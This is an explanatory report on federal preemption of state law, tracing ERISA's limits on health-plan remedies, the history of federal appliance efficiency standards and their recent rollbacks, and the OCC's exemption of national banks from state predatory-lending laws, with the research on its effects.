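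ERISA's savings clause preserves state laws that regulate insurance. Dent's addition, known as the deemer clause, forbids states to treat an employer's plan as an insurer. *ERISA Preemption and State PBM Laws* (2026), from NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, explains their combined effect. If an employer buys a policy, the state regulates the policy and so, indirectly, the plan. If an employer pays claims from its own funds (self-funding), state insurance law does not apply, even if the employer hires an insurance company to process the claims.

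In 1985, the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law requiring health insurance policies to include mental health benefits. The Court acknowledged that states could regulate insured plans in this way but not self-funded ones.

KFF's 2026 survey found that 71 percent of workers with coverage from their own employer are in self-funded plans, compared with 67 percent in its *Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2025). The 2026 share is 85 percent at firms with 200 or more workers and 25 percent at smaller firms. A state law requiring insurers to cover a treatment therefore does nothing for most of these workers, and an employer can avoid the requirement by switching to a self-funded plan.

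### A remedy that excludes the harm

The limits on lawsuits affect workers in both kinds of plan. ERISA lets a member sue for benefits the plan owes, or for a court order enforcing the plan's terms. It does not let a member collect damages for an injury caused by a refusal of benefits.

In *Pilot Life Insurance Co. v. Dedeaux* (1987), a Mississippi worker who had hurt his back accused an insurer of repeatedly stopping and restarting his disability payments. He sued under state law, which allowed extra damages for breaking a contract in bad faith. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. It held that the savings clause did not protect the state rule, because the rule was not aimed specifically at insurance, and that Congress had meant ERISA's remedies to be exclusive. The Court reasoned that Congress had balanced fair handling of claims against the public interest in encouraging employers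 to set up plans, and that state damages would upset that balance.

Texas tried a more targeted law in 1997. It made insurers and managed care companies liable for damages if they failed to use ordinary care in treatment decisions, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Supreme Court Rulings Affecting Employer-Sponsored Health Plans* (2004). Two patients sued under it. Juan Davila's doctor had prescribed Vioxx for arthritis, but Aetna refused to pay for it. Davila took another painkiller instead and, by his account, had a reaction so severe that he needed hospital care. Ruby Calad went home after surgery because a nurse at her insurer, CIGNA, would not approve the longer stay her doctor recommended, and complications sent her back to the hospital.

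In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila*, Justice Clarence Thomas (2004) wrote for a unanimous Court that ERISA displaced both claims. He reasoned that any state remedy that "duplicates, supplements or supplants" the federal one, as quoted in The New York Times, conflicts with Congress's intent. Thomas noted that the patients could have paid for the care themselves and sued for reimbursement, or asked a judge for an immediate order. According to FindLaw, Davila's lawyer had already responded to that suggestion at oral argument, saying that if his client had been rich, he would not have needed a health plan from his employer.

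In a separate opinion in *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice Stephen Breyer, agreed that precedent required this result but objected to the law that produced it. She wrote that the Court had read ERISA's override of state law broadly and its federal remedies narrowly, which left a "regulatory vacuum" in which nearly all state remedies were gone and few federal ones had replaced them. She called on Congress and the Court to revisit the subject.

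### One wrongful refusal, before and after

The figures in this example are illustrative. A patient's health plan covers hospital care after surgery for as long as she needs it. Her doctor orders three more days, which would cost $6,000, but the insurer misreads the plan and refuses to pay. She goes home, develops an infection and misses five months of work. She loses $25,000 in wages and pays $4,000 toward new medical bills, and a jury would value her pain at $50,000.

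In 1973 she could have sued in state court for breach of contract, though she would probably have recovered little because courts then tended to read plan documents strictly. Under the 1997 Texas statute she could have sought the full $79,000 and possibly punitive damages. Since *Davila* she can recover at most the $6,000 benefit, and there may be nothing to reimburse because she went home and never incurred the hospital bill.

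The limit also lowers what a wrongful refusal costs the insurer. Suppose it wrongly refuses 100 such patients and 10 of them sue and win. Under the Texas statute it pays $790,000, more than the $600,000 it saved by refusing. Under ERISA it pays at most $60,000 and keeps $540,000. Even if all 100 sue and win, it pays only what it should have paid at the start, plus any legal fees a judge adds. Without the threat of damages, an insurer still has other reasons to avoid wrongful refusals, such as the risk of losing employers' business.

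### What Congress supplied later

Congress sometimes quickly closed a gap that ERISA had created. In *Shaw v. Delta Air Lines* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that ERISA had overridden New York's ban on pregnancy discrimination in benefit plans, insofar as the ban went further than federal law. By then the dispute concerned only the years before 1979, when a federal ban began to cover benefit plans.

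Other federal rules came one at a time. For example, a 1996 law requires plans that cover childbirth to pay for at least 48 hours in the hospital after most births. *Regulating Employee Health and Welfare Plans*, testimony from the Employee Benefit Research Institute (EBRI), described the regulation of health plans as a patchwork without "a national policy focus", although the override was meant to make the rules uniform.

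The most serious attempts to restore a right to damages came before *Davila*. In July 1999 the Senate passed a patients' rights bill that left ERISA's limits on lawsuits in place. In October the House voted 275 to 151 for a stronger bill, sponsored by Charlie Norwood, a Georgia Republican, and John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, that would have let injured patients sue their plans under state law. Negotiators could not reconcile the two bills before that Congress ended.

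In June 2001 the Senate voted 59 to 36 for a bill with a right to sue. In August the House passed its own version, with tighter limits on lawsuits that Norwood had negotiated with President George W. Bush. The chambers again failed to agree on a common text, and the bills expired at the end of that Congress. Both chambers had now passed a patients' rights bill twice, and the main dispute was over how far patients could sue. Employers and insurers warned that lawsuits would raise premiums and cause some firms to drop coverage. They were also better placed if negotiations failed, because the override would remain and they would still face no damages.

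The Affordable Care Act of 2010 came closer to a replacement, 36 years after ERISA. Many of its rules apply to self-funded plans too. It banned annual and lifetime dollar limits on essential benefits, capped members' yearly costs for covered care and let patients get an independent review of many refused claims. But self-funded plans do not have to cover all the essential benefits that the act requires in small-business insurance policies.

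That exception matters more as small firms adopt level-funded plans, which combine a small self-funded part with insurance against large claims. KFF found that 38 percent of covered workers at smaller firms were in such plans in 2026. The plans may consider workers' health when setting prices, and they too can omit some essential benefits.

The 2010 act did not change ERISA's limits on damages. The patient in the example could now ask an independent reviewer to overturn the refusal, perhaps in time to prevent the infection. If the review came too late, she still could not collect the $79,000.

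### Did uniform rules encourage coverage?

Employers argue that health plans are voluntary and that firms are more willing to offer them under one set of rules. Kilberg and Heron name the growth of benefit plans as one of ERISA's three main purposes. AHIP (2026), the health insurers' trade group, stresses that ERISA's standards are the same for employees in different states. PCMA, which represents the companies that manage drug benefits, calls preemption the "cornerstone" of employer coverage. The argument is strongest for a company with workers in many states, which might otherwise need a different plan in each.

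The coverage figures fit this account. KFF found that 98 percent of firms with 200 to 999 workers and more than 99 percent of larger firms offer health benefits. Smaller firms, which are more likely to buy state-regulated insurance, offer benefits less often.

These figures show that nearly all large firms offer coverage under the override, but not that they do so because of it. Large employers also spread medical risk over more people, and the Affordable Care Act penalizes those that offer no coverage. Tax law favors employer health benefits at firms of every size. A proper test would compare similar firms with and without the override, but few firms are without it because it applies almost everywhere. The employers' case also does not require an absence of federal rules, since a national standard for benefits or damages would be just as uniform, and the objection to such a standard is its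 cost.

### What the states have regained since 2020

The Supreme Court began to narrow the "relate to" clause in 1995, when it let New York add surcharges to hospital bills. In *Rutledge v. Pharmaceutical Care Management Association* (2020), it upheld an Arkansas law on pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug benefits for insurers and employers. The law requires these companies to reimburse pharmacies at least what the pharmacies paid for a drug. According to NAIC's guidance, *Rutledge* means a state may raise a plan's costs, but may not force it to adopt a particular scheme of coverage or interfere with nationally uniform administration.

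Lower courts have disagreed about where that line falls. In 2021 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld North Dakota's law on these companies, but in 2023 the Tenth Circuit struck down parts of Oklahoma's, which regulated the networks of pharmacies that patients could use. The Supreme Court declined to review the Oklahoma case in June 2025. On April 7, 2026, the Sixth Circuit held that ERISA overrode parts of Tennessee's pharmacy laws for self-funded plans (Mealey's, *6th Circuit Affirms That ERISA Partly Preempts Tennessee PBM Laws*, 2026). But in August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a challenge to an Arkansas rule (Mealey's, *7th Circuit Affirms Decision Against Fund That Sought ERISA Preemption Ruling*, 2026).

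In Bloomberg Government's *State Pharmacy Laws Under Microscope After Appeals Court Rulings*, a lawyer who advises health plans said the state laws would be harder to defend but were far from defunct. States have thus recovered some control over what drug-benefit companies pay pharmacies. None of these cases concerned damages for patients, and *Pilot Life* and *Davila* still govern lawsuits over refused care.

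## Appliance efficiency rules: a federal decision to set no standard

ERISA left injured patients without a remedy because Congress never wrote one. Congress did order national efficiency rules for household appliances in 1978, but the Department of Energy decided that none were needed. Under the 1978 law, that decision also overrode the states' rules. A court rejected the decision in 1985. Two years later, Congress again traded state rules for national standards, but this time the national standards were already written.

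### From voluntary targets to an order

California adopted the country's first appliance efficiency standards in 1974, according to the Department of Energy's *History and Impacts*. Several states were setting their own standards when Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act in 1975. GAO's *Energy Efficiency* (2007) reports that states and manufacturers generally expected uniform federal rules to save energy and lower prices.

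The 1975 act followed an oil embargo that had cut off about a third of American oil imports. It relied on voluntary targets for 13 kinds of appliance. For the ten priority kinds, the targets called for models made in 1980 to be, as a group, at least 20 percent more efficient than models made in 1972. Federal officials would start work on a mandatory standard only if manufacturers looked likely to miss a target.

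President Carter's advisers complained that this allowed mandatory standards "only after long delays", and in 1978 Congress dropped the targets. It ordered the department to set mandatory standards for all 13 appliances, beginning with nine. Each standard had to bring the greatest improvement that was technologically feasible and economically justified. The department could issue a standard only if it would save a "significant" amount of energy. The House had added that condition after extending the order to six appliances that used relatively little energy.

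State rules could stay in force until the department decided about each appliance. This resembles the safest design in the earlier worked example, in which the old rule lasts until a new one replaces it. But any decision by the department preempted state rules, even a finding that no standard was warranted. After such a finding, a state could apply for an exemption.

The American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE) campaigned for standards. According to its *Appliance & Equipment Efficiency Standards*, manufacturers generally went along with the law once Congress had made additions that they believed would keep the department from issuing standards.

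### How the department reached "no standard"

In June 1980 the department proposed standards for eight appliances and found all eight justified. The law required final rules by January 2, 1981. That month the outgoing Carter administration told a congressional committee that the work was complete except for "fine-tuning". In February the new Reagan administration announced that it would ask Congress to repeal the program and would reassess the data in any case.

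The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and Consumers Union sued in October 1981 to force the department to act. In April 1982 the department proposed to set no standard for any of the eight appliance types. It settled the suit by promising final rules by October 29, but missed that date too. On December 22 it published its decision to set no standard for kitchen ranges and ovens or for clothes dryers, and in August 1983 it did the same for the other six.

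Much of the reversal came from a new definition of "significant". In 1980 the department had based its thresholds for significant savings on the statute. Congress allowed it to add other appliances to the program if they used more than 150 kilowatt-hours a year per household and 4.2 billion nationwide, and the 1975 act had sought a 20 percent improvement. The department took 20 percent of each amount, so a standard had to save more than 30 kilowatt-hours a year per appliance and more than 840 million nationwide.

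Under the 1982 definition, a standard had to pass one of three tests:

- It saved 10,000 barrels of oil a day, or natural gas with the same energy content. Oil and gas savings could not be added together.
- It saved 1 percent of the country's electricity.
- It cut the appliance's own energy use by 16.67 percent, measured in a year when most older models had worn out. (An appliance that is 20 percent more efficient does the same work with 1/1.2 of the energy, which is a cut of one-sixth.)

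Ten thousand barrels of oil a day contain about seven times as much energy as the 840 million kilowatt-hours a year in the 1980 test. The department argued that Congress mainly wanted to reduce oil imports, and that the 1980 threshold counted savings too small to show up in national statistics. Seven of the eight appliances failed all three new tests. Central air conditioners passed, but the department found that a standard for them would not be economically justified.

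### What the court found wrong

In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Herrington* (1985), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled for the challengers, who included California, Minnesota and New York. Judge Patricia Wald wrote that these "no-standard standards" had "preempted state regulation without imposing any federal regulation at all".

Wald accepted that the department had wide discretion to decide how much energy was significant. But the significance test came first, and the department had to discard a standard that failed it even if the standard cost nobody anything. Any standard that passed still faced a full review of costs and benefits. She concluded that Congress must have meant the test to rule out only standards with trivial savings.

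She then compared the department's projected savings with the annual energy use that Congress had thought made a type of appliance worth regulating. Standards for three appliances would each have saved more than that amount every year, yet the department had called the savings insignificant for two of them. The court also held that the department had wrongly kept interested parties from questioning employees who worked on the rules and had not properly studied the environmental effects.

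The ruling came four and a half years after the original deadline and didn't itself create a federal standard. It removed the federal decision that had blocked state rules, so the states' existing rules applied and they could write more. The challengers succeeded partly because Congress had included numbers elsewhere in the statute. Without those numbers, the judges would have had much less to measure the department's discretion against.

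### The agreement of 1986

Several states had been considering their own standards while the federal program stalled. After *Herrington*, manufacturers faced those rules with no federal decision to override them. By 1986 they preferred uniform federal standards, according to the Energy Department's *History of Federal Appliance Standards*. That year, after negotiations, manufacturers and environmental and efficiency groups agreed to support national standards for a range of products, according to ACEEE.

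President Reagan blocked the resulting bill late in 1986 with a pocket veto, in which a president lets a bill die unsigned after Congress has adjourned. Its sponsors reintroduced it early in 1987, and both chambers passed it by overwhelming margins. Reagan signed it as the National Appliance Energy Conservation Act on March 17. *Appliance standards pass*, an article from the time, estimated that consumers would save a net $28 billion, although the average appliance would cost more to buy.

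Manufacturers got the uniformity they wanted, because a state could not go beyond a federal standard without a waiver from the department. In return, Congress wrote efficiency levels for the major home appliances into the statute and gave the department a schedule for reviewing them. It also barred the department from weakening a standard, under what is known as the anti-backsliding rule.

| | 1978 law | 1987 law |
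|---|---|---|
| National standards on the day of signing | None | Written into the act for major home appliances |
| What overrode state rules | Any department decision, including a refusal | A federal standard |
| If the department did nothing more | State rules continued | The act's standards continued |
| If the department decided against a new standard | Neither state nor federal rules | The existing federal standard continued |

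The fallback had also changed. Under the 1978 law, officials who opposed regulation could ensure on their own that there were no rules. In 1986 the fallback was state regulation, so manufacturers had a reason to accept terms they had resisted earlier. This fits Hills's account of car manufacturers and Romer and Rosenthal's model of the fallback. The environmental groups also had a reason to settle, since a national standard would cover states that had no rules.

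### Updates that came late or not at all

The 1987 act protected the public from having no standard, but it did little to keep standards up to date. The Government Accountability Office found in 2007 that the department had missed all 34 deadlines then due for 20 categories of product. It had issued 11 rules late and had not issued the other 23, with delays of up to 15 years. This record was far worse than is usual for federal agencies.

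Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that the delays would lose at least $28 billion in savings by 2030 on the four kinds of home appliance that use the most energy. The department projected that the consumer standards it had already set would save nearly $125 billion by then. The old standards thus kept most of their value, but the country lost the additional savings from newer technology. States could not make up the difference without a waiver.

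GAO could not establish why the department was so late because the department kept no record of how long each stage of its work took. Department officials disagreed about the causes. Outside experts blamed slow legal review, too few resources and low priority.

In September 2005, 15 states, New York City, NRDC and two groups representing low-income consumers sued the department. It settled in 2006, and NRDC's *Energy Department Agrees to Accelerate* describes a court-approved timetable covering nearly two dozen products over five years. Congress meanwhile returned to its 1987 method of putting agreed standards straight into law, which lawmakers explained in a House report avoided "long and potentially contentious" rulemaking. A 2007 law also required the department to review every standard within six years of its last revision.

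The department fell behind again, and by 2021 it was late on 33 rulemakings, roughly half of its inventory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026). It settled another lawsuit in 2022 and agreed to complete 20 overdue rules during 2023 and 2024. Klass (2019) describes this kind of stagnation under federal preemption as "regulatory ossification" and proposes changes to the federal laws that would draw on the states' experience without creating 50 different sets of rules.

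### The ban on weakening since 2025

On May 12, 2025, the Department of Energy announced that it would eliminate or reduce 47 regulations, including 24 actions on efficiency and water standards. For some products, it proposed returning to the standards Congress had written. For conventional ovens, that would leave only a ban on constantly burning pilot lights in gas models with an electrical cord, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOE Proposes Rescission of Conservation Standards for Several Covered Products* (2025). For compact clothes washers, the Department of Energy (2025) acknowledged that its proposal would leave no efficiency requirement, because Congress had set numbers only for standard-size machines. If states remained preempted for such a product, neither a federal nor a state efficiency standard would apply to it, as in 1982.

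The department gave several reasons why the anti-backsliding rule did not prevent it from rescinding standards. It argued that the rule protects only the levels Congress wrote, not the stricter ones the department later added. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOE Announces New Wave of Energy Efficiency Rollbacks* (2025), a law firm's note, also reports the argument that rescinding a standard is not the same as prescribing a weaker one. The department also contended that the rule does not cover products the statute does not name.

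The main precedent goes against the first argument. In *NRDC v. Abraham*, the federal appeals court in New York held that the department may not weaken a published standard, even if manufacturers still have years to comply. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) quotes that ruling to counter the department's reading but adds that other decisions may help the department on water use. Another appeals court has found that the department has no power to limit the water that dishwashers and washing machines use.

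As of August 2026, the ban had mostly held. Of the 24 actions, the Congressional Research Service counted 21 proposals, one request for information and only two final rules. One ended federal coverage of certain gas products, and the other repealed a definition of "showerhead". The ban may have slowed the department, but no court had yet ruled on the department's new arguments, so the small number of final rules is weak evidence that the ban would survive a lawsuit.

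A standard can also be lost for reasons the ban doesn't cover. Kitchen ranges and ovens were among the first appliances the department refused to regulate in 1982. It set efficiency standards for them in 2024, effective in 2028, but used a fast procedure that didn't allow public comment before the rule became final. On August 11, 2026, an appeals court ordered the department to reconsider (Farah, 2026, *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances*).

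The ban also does not bind Congress. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked three recent rules that would have tightened standards for tankless gas water heaters, walk-in coolers and freezers, and commercial refrigerators.

### The significance test returns

The department and its critics in Congress have also revisited the word the 1982 refusals were based on. The newer tests use quads (quadrillions of British thermal units). One quad is about 1 percent of the energy the United States uses in a year.

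| Test | Savings required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 proposal | 840 million kilowatt-hours a year nationwide and 30 per appliance | Dropped by the next administration |
| 1982 rule | Any of the three tests described above | Struck down in 1985 |
| 2020 rule | 0.3 quads over 30 years, or 10 percent of the product's energy use | Reversed in 2021, never applied |
| House bill passed in February 2026 | Same as the 2020 rule | Sent to a Senate committee |
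| July 2026 proposal | 10 percent of the product's energy use, or 2 quads, over 30 years | Proposed |

The Congressional Research Service calculated that the 0.3-quad threshold would have blocked 14 of the 26 rules the department issued between 2013 and 2017. Those 14 rules accounted for 8 percent of the energy saved. Supporters can argue that the country would have kept almost all the savings with about half the rules. The researchers counter that a small saving may still be worthwhile if it costs manufacturers little and lowers people's bills.

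The Department of Energy's announcement of the latest test, *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026), promised to "permanently end" appliance mandates. A procedural rule cannot do that, since a later administration can reverse it, as happened in 2021. A statute would last longer. The House bill, which passed 217 to 190 (Portuondo, *House approves bill gutting DOE authority over appliance efficiency*, 2026), would let the department revoke existing standards and end the six-year reviews.

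Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced a bill in August, and his committee heard testimony on it on September 16. The bill would let the department weaken existing standards, according to SEJ's *Bill Could Obstruct New Efficiency Standards for Appliances—and Repeal Old Ones* (2026). One advocate said it would make new standards "essentially impossible" (Dalban, *A New Bill Could Help Obstruct Future Energy Efficiency Standards*, 2026).

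Manufacturers told the Department of Energy that its proposed procedure would make standard-setting more predictable but should not apply to standards already final, according to *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes* (Walton, 2026). Companies can need up to five years to redesign products for a new standard, and those that have already done so could lose out to competitors selling cheaper, less efficient models.

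## State laws against predatory lending before the 2008 crisis

In 1994 Congress told the Federal Reserve to prohibit unfair mortgage practices but set no deadline. The Fed did not issue general rules until July 2008, after the market for the riskiest loans had collapsed. Congress did set deadlines for the Department of Energy's appliance standards, so environmental groups could sue when the department missed one.

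States began passing their own laws against predatory lending in 1999. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that charters and supervises national banks, exempted those banks from most of these laws and said that its own supervision would protect borrowers. Because the exemption covered only some lenders, economists were later able to estimate its effects.

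### What the lenders did

Predatory lending has no single legal definition. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016) lists its usual forms: charging exorbitant fees, steering borrowers into higher interest rates than they qualified for, lending without considering whether they could repay, and penalizing early repayment. Most predatory loans were subprime, meaning they went to people with weak credit.

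A lender could profit without foreclosing. In a hypothetical example, a homeowner owes $90,000 on a house worth $150,000. A lender persuades her to refinance at no better rate and adds $7,000 in fees to the debt. Two years later it persuades her to refinance again and adds $7,500. Ignoring the little principal she has repaid, she now owes $104,500 and has lost $14,500 of her equity for nothing. Critics call this loan flipping. A penalty for early repayment makes it expensive for her to move to a better lender.

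A witness from Self-Help, a nonprofit lender in North Carolina, told the Senate Banking Committee about trying to help one man out of such a loan. The loan came from a company that was making 18,000 mortgage loans a year in that state alone.

### A federal law with a narrow reach

The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 restricted the terms of "high-cost" loans. It did not cover loans to buy a home, and it covered refinancing only if the interest rate was more than 10 percentage points above the yield on Treasury securities or the fees exceeded 8 percent of the loan. According to Di Maggio and Kermani, loans above these thresholds made up just 1 percent of subprime home mortgages.

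The same act ordered the Fed to prohibit mortgage practices that it found unfair, deceptive or designed to evade the law. This power covered every mortgage lender, whatever the loan's price. In 2001 the Fed lowered the interest threshold for first mortgages to 8 points and adopted a few narrow bans, including one on lenders refinancing their own high-cost loans within a year. It did not adopt general rules, largely out of concern that they would also cut off legitimate credit. Congress did nothing further from 1995 through the subprime boom, according to *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection* (Engel and McCoy, 2012).

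In July 2008 the Fed issued rules requiring lenders to verify income and consider ability to repay before making higher-priced loans. Most of the rules took effect in October 2009. By then, subprime lending and lending to the next-riskiest class of borrowers, known as Alt-A, had fallen almost to zero from $185 billion in 2005.

### What the states did

North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law in 1999. It banned refinancings that gave the borrower no real benefit. It also lowered the fee threshold for high-cost loans to 5 percent and prohibited lenders from adding the fees to the debt on loans above that threshold. Both refinancings in the example would have broken these rules.

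Georgia's 2002 law went further by making investors who bought high-cost loans liable for the original lender's violations. This mattered because most subprime lenders sold their loans to investors, who pooled them into securities. In January 2003 Standard & Poor's, a credit rating agency, refused to rate securities that contained certain Georgia loans because it could not put a limit on the liability. Georgia's legislature narrowed the law in March.

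By the end of 2007, 25 states and the District of Columbia had laws modeled on the federal act, but eight of those laws covered only loans that the federal act already covered. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) counted 20 states, plus the District, with strong laws before 2007.

Di Maggio and Kermani cite research linking strong state laws against predatory lending to 43 percent fewer early-repayment penalties, 40 percent fewer adjustable-rate mortgages and a lower risk of default among riskier borrowers. They also cite a study of eight large lenders that found fewer subprime loans in states with such laws. Supporters took this as evidence that the laws kept out bad loans, while opponents took it as evidence that people were losing access to credit.

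### The OCC's order and its rule

National City Bank asked the OCC whether Georgia's law applied to it. On August 5, 2003, the OCC ruled that the law did not apply to the bank or to First Franklin, its subprime lending subsidiary. The same day, the agency proposed a rule for all national banks and their subsidiaries. It published the final rule in January 2004, and the rule took effect on February 12.

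The rule, reprinted in the OCC's *Federal Preemption of State and Local Fair Lending and Mortgage Lending Laws* (2010), overrode state laws on interest rates, repayment schedules, disclosure and other terms of credit. State laws on contracts, crimes, taxes and the like still applied. The OCC argued that lending had become a national business and that differing state rules raised costs for banks and their customers. One commenter on its proposal estimated that adapting one computer system to the lending laws of three states and the District of Columbia would take 250 days of programming. The agency added that Georgia's law had caused investors to stop buying certain mortgages and many lenders to stop lending there.

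Bagley (2004) replied that the state laws barely affected the banks' lending powers and created no spillovers into other states. This is close to Nash's test for overriding state law without a federal rule. The computer costs are some evidence of such spillovers, but the shortage of credit in Georgia mostly hurt Georgians, who could vote for a different legislature.

State attorneys general and bank regulators also objected to the OCC's legal standard. In 1996 the Supreme Court had said that states could regulate national banks where doing so did not "prevent or significantly interfere" with a bank's powers. The OCC overrode any state law that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" those powers, a test its critics considered much easier to meet. The agency said its wording only distilled the Court's decisions. Hawke (2004), then the comptroller, told the Senate that substantial precedent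 supported overriding the types of law on the list.

### What borrowers got in return

The OCC included a federal replacement in the same rule. The rule prohibited national banks from making consumer loans based mainly on what they could recover by foreclosing, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. It also barred unfair or deceptive lending practices. The agency cited its enforcement record, including an order that required one bank to pay its customers more than $300 million.

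The prohibition on lending based on foreclosure value applied nationwide, including in states with no law of their own. But a bank could use "any reasonable method" to judge whether a borrower could repay. *Neglect and Inaction*, a critique by the advocacy group Center for Responsible Lending, cites law professor Patricia McCoy's testimony that the standard was vague in design and execution.

Commenters had asked the OCC to ban specific practices, such as loan flipping. The OCC answered in a footnote that it had no authority to define particular practices as unfair by regulation and could only bring cases against individual banks. The Fed had that authority but was not using it. The state laws that the OCC displaced contained specific bans, so borrowers lost those bans and were left with an agency's judgment about individual banks.

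The OCC had claimed the same freedom for the mortgage companies that national banks owned, and Michigan contested this. Wachovia Mortgage gave up its Michigan registration after it became a subsidiary of Wachovia Bank in 2003. Linda Watters, the state's insurance and financial services commissioner, said it could no longer lend there. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank*, the Supreme Court ruled for the company, 5 to 3, in April 2007, about two weeks after New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, filed for bankruptcy. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the National Bank Act protected a bank's mortgage business whether the bank ran it directly or through a subsidiary. The Court relied on the statute, so it did not decide how much weight the OCC's regulation deserved.

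### Did the exempted loans get worse?

Ding and colleagues compared loans from national banks, which the rule exempted from state law, with loans from independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey it. The comparison covered states with and without strong laws, before and after February 2004. The sample was 1.1 million 30-year subprime and Alt-A mortgages made from 2002 through 2006 and sold to investors. Between December 2006 and December 2008, 23 percent of the loans defaulted, meaning the borrower fell at least 90 days behind.

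The results use odds ratios. The odds of default are the chance that a loan defaults divided by the chance that it does not, and the comparison group was national banks' loans in states without strong laws. For fixed-rate refinancings, the calculation ran as follows:

- Before the rule, national banks' loans in states with strong laws had odds 35 percent lower than the comparison group, a ratio of 0.653.
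- After the rule, the odds were only 14 percent lower, a ratio of about 0.86. The ratio had therefore risen by about 32 percent.
- The same ratio for independent companies rose by roughly 10 percent, which the researchers took as the change in market conditions.
- Dividing one change by the other leaves an increase of about 20 percent, which they attributed to the exemption.

National banks also made riskier kinds of loans. Between 2002–2003 and 2005–2006, their odds of making a loan with risky features in the same market rose by about half relative to national banks elsewhere. The corresponding increase for independent companies was 18 percent.

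The effect was small or absent for other loans. For adjustable-rate refinancings it was about 1 percent in 2004 and zero in 2005–2006. On home-purchase loans, national banks did as well as or better than the independent companies. Ding and colleagues suggest that this was because most state laws were stricter about refinancing. If so, the exemption did damage where state laws had protected borrowers most, but the stricter laws do not explain the difference between fixed- and adjustable-rate refinancings.

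The published version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), found its most robust results among adjustable-rate refinancings and concluded only that the exemption "may" raise default risk. The strongest effect appeared in a different type of loan in the earlier version, which is a reason to trust the general direction of the results more than any single figure.

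The 2010 sample left out loans that borrowers had paid off or lost to foreclosure before December 2006, as well as loans that lenders kept. About a quarter of the loans in the underlying data were in California. The study could not measure lost equity, so it would count a borrower like the one in the example, who kept paying, as a success.

### Lending, house prices and jobs

Di Maggio and Kermani used the same rule to study what happened to whole communities. The exemption should have mattered only in states with strong laws, and most in counties where national banks already made many of the loans. So, in states with strong laws, they took the change after 2004 in counties with many national-bank loans and subtracted the change in counties with few. They then subtracted the same difference in states without strong laws. This triple-difference design removes the influence of anything that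 affected all national banks or all counties in a state.

In states with strong laws, annual home-purchase lending after the exemption was 11 to 15 percent higher in the tenth of counties where national banks were most important than in the tenth where they were least important. The estimated effect of 10 percent more lending was a 3.3 percentage point rise in annual house-price growth and a rise of about 2 percent in employment at businesses that serve local customers, such as shops and restaurants.

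During the boom, delinquencies in the most exposed counties were about 30 percent lower, presumably because people in trouble could refinance or sell. A review of the OCC's rule in 2006 would have found more credit, more jobs and fewer missed payments. In the bust, lending fell 21 percent further in these counties than in the least exposed ones, and from 2008 to 2010 delinquencies were about 30 percent higher.

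Several checks support the results for the boom. The exposed and unexposed counties had moved in parallel before 2004. The researchers found no effect in states without strong laws, where the exemption changed nothing. They also found a slightly smaller effect on lending and house prices among neighborhoods within 10 or 15 miles of a border between a state with a strong law and one without. Di Maggio and Kermani acknowledge that the results for the bust are less secure, because they cannot use the rule's introduction in the same way and have to rely on the counties' earlier exposure.

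They also estimate that the growth of credit to riskier borrowers explains between 17 and 30 percent of the national boom and bust in house prices. That estimate covers all the growth in subprime lending, and the OCC's rule was only one cause of that growth, so it does not show the share due to the exemption.

### The comptroller's reply

In April 2010 the commission Congress had created to investigate the financial crisis questioned Hawke's successor, John Dugan. Its chairman, Phil Angelides, told him, "You tied the hands of the states and then you sat on your hands" (Medill (2010)). In *Statement of John C. Dugan*, Dugan (2010) answered that if the exemption had caused the crisis, national banks and federal thrifts would have made most of the bad loans. But from 2005 through 2007 national banks and their subsidiaries made about 10 percent of subprime loans and 12 percent of subprime and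 Alt-A loans combined. Lenders subject to state law made 72 percent of the combined total. Dugan conceded that some national banks had made poor loans and taken very large losses.

The figures come from the OCC's *Activities of National Banks Related to Subprime Lending* (2010), which analyzed nearly 5 million loans. About 43 percent of the loans in the underlying database had no lender's name, but the agency tried several ways of assigning loans whose lender was uncertain and never put the national banks' share above about 15 percent. The foreclosure columns below include loans on which foreclosure proceedings began before November 2009.

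| Lender | Share of subprime and Alt-A loans | Subprime loans entering foreclosure | Alt-A loans entering foreclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| National banks (OCC) | 12.1% | 25.9% | 13.6% |
| Federal thrifts | 15.9% | 31.2% | 21.5% |
| State banks supervised by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | 8.9% | 24.4% | 28.1% |
| State banks supervised by the Fed | 6.0% | 25.4% | 24.2% |
| Lenders with no federal bank supervisor | 57.1% | 26.5% | 24.9% |

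Dugan was right that exempting national banks cannot have been the main cause of the crisis. Most of the bad loans came from companies that states had the power to regulate, and many states either passed no strong law or failed to stop these lenders. But his defense has several weaknesses.

National banks' better foreclosure record came almost entirely from Alt-A loans. Their subprime loans, the kind the state laws mainly targeted, entered foreclosure nearly as often as those from lenders under only state authority. The comparison does not adjust for differences in borrowers or location.

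Federal thrifts, which specialize in home loans, were also exempt from state lending laws. Their own regulator had exempted them in 1996, and they had the worst subprime record in the table. National banks and federal thrifts together made 28 percent of the loans. Some of the other 72 percent may have been exempt too, because some states let their own banks ignore state law to the same extent that national banks could.

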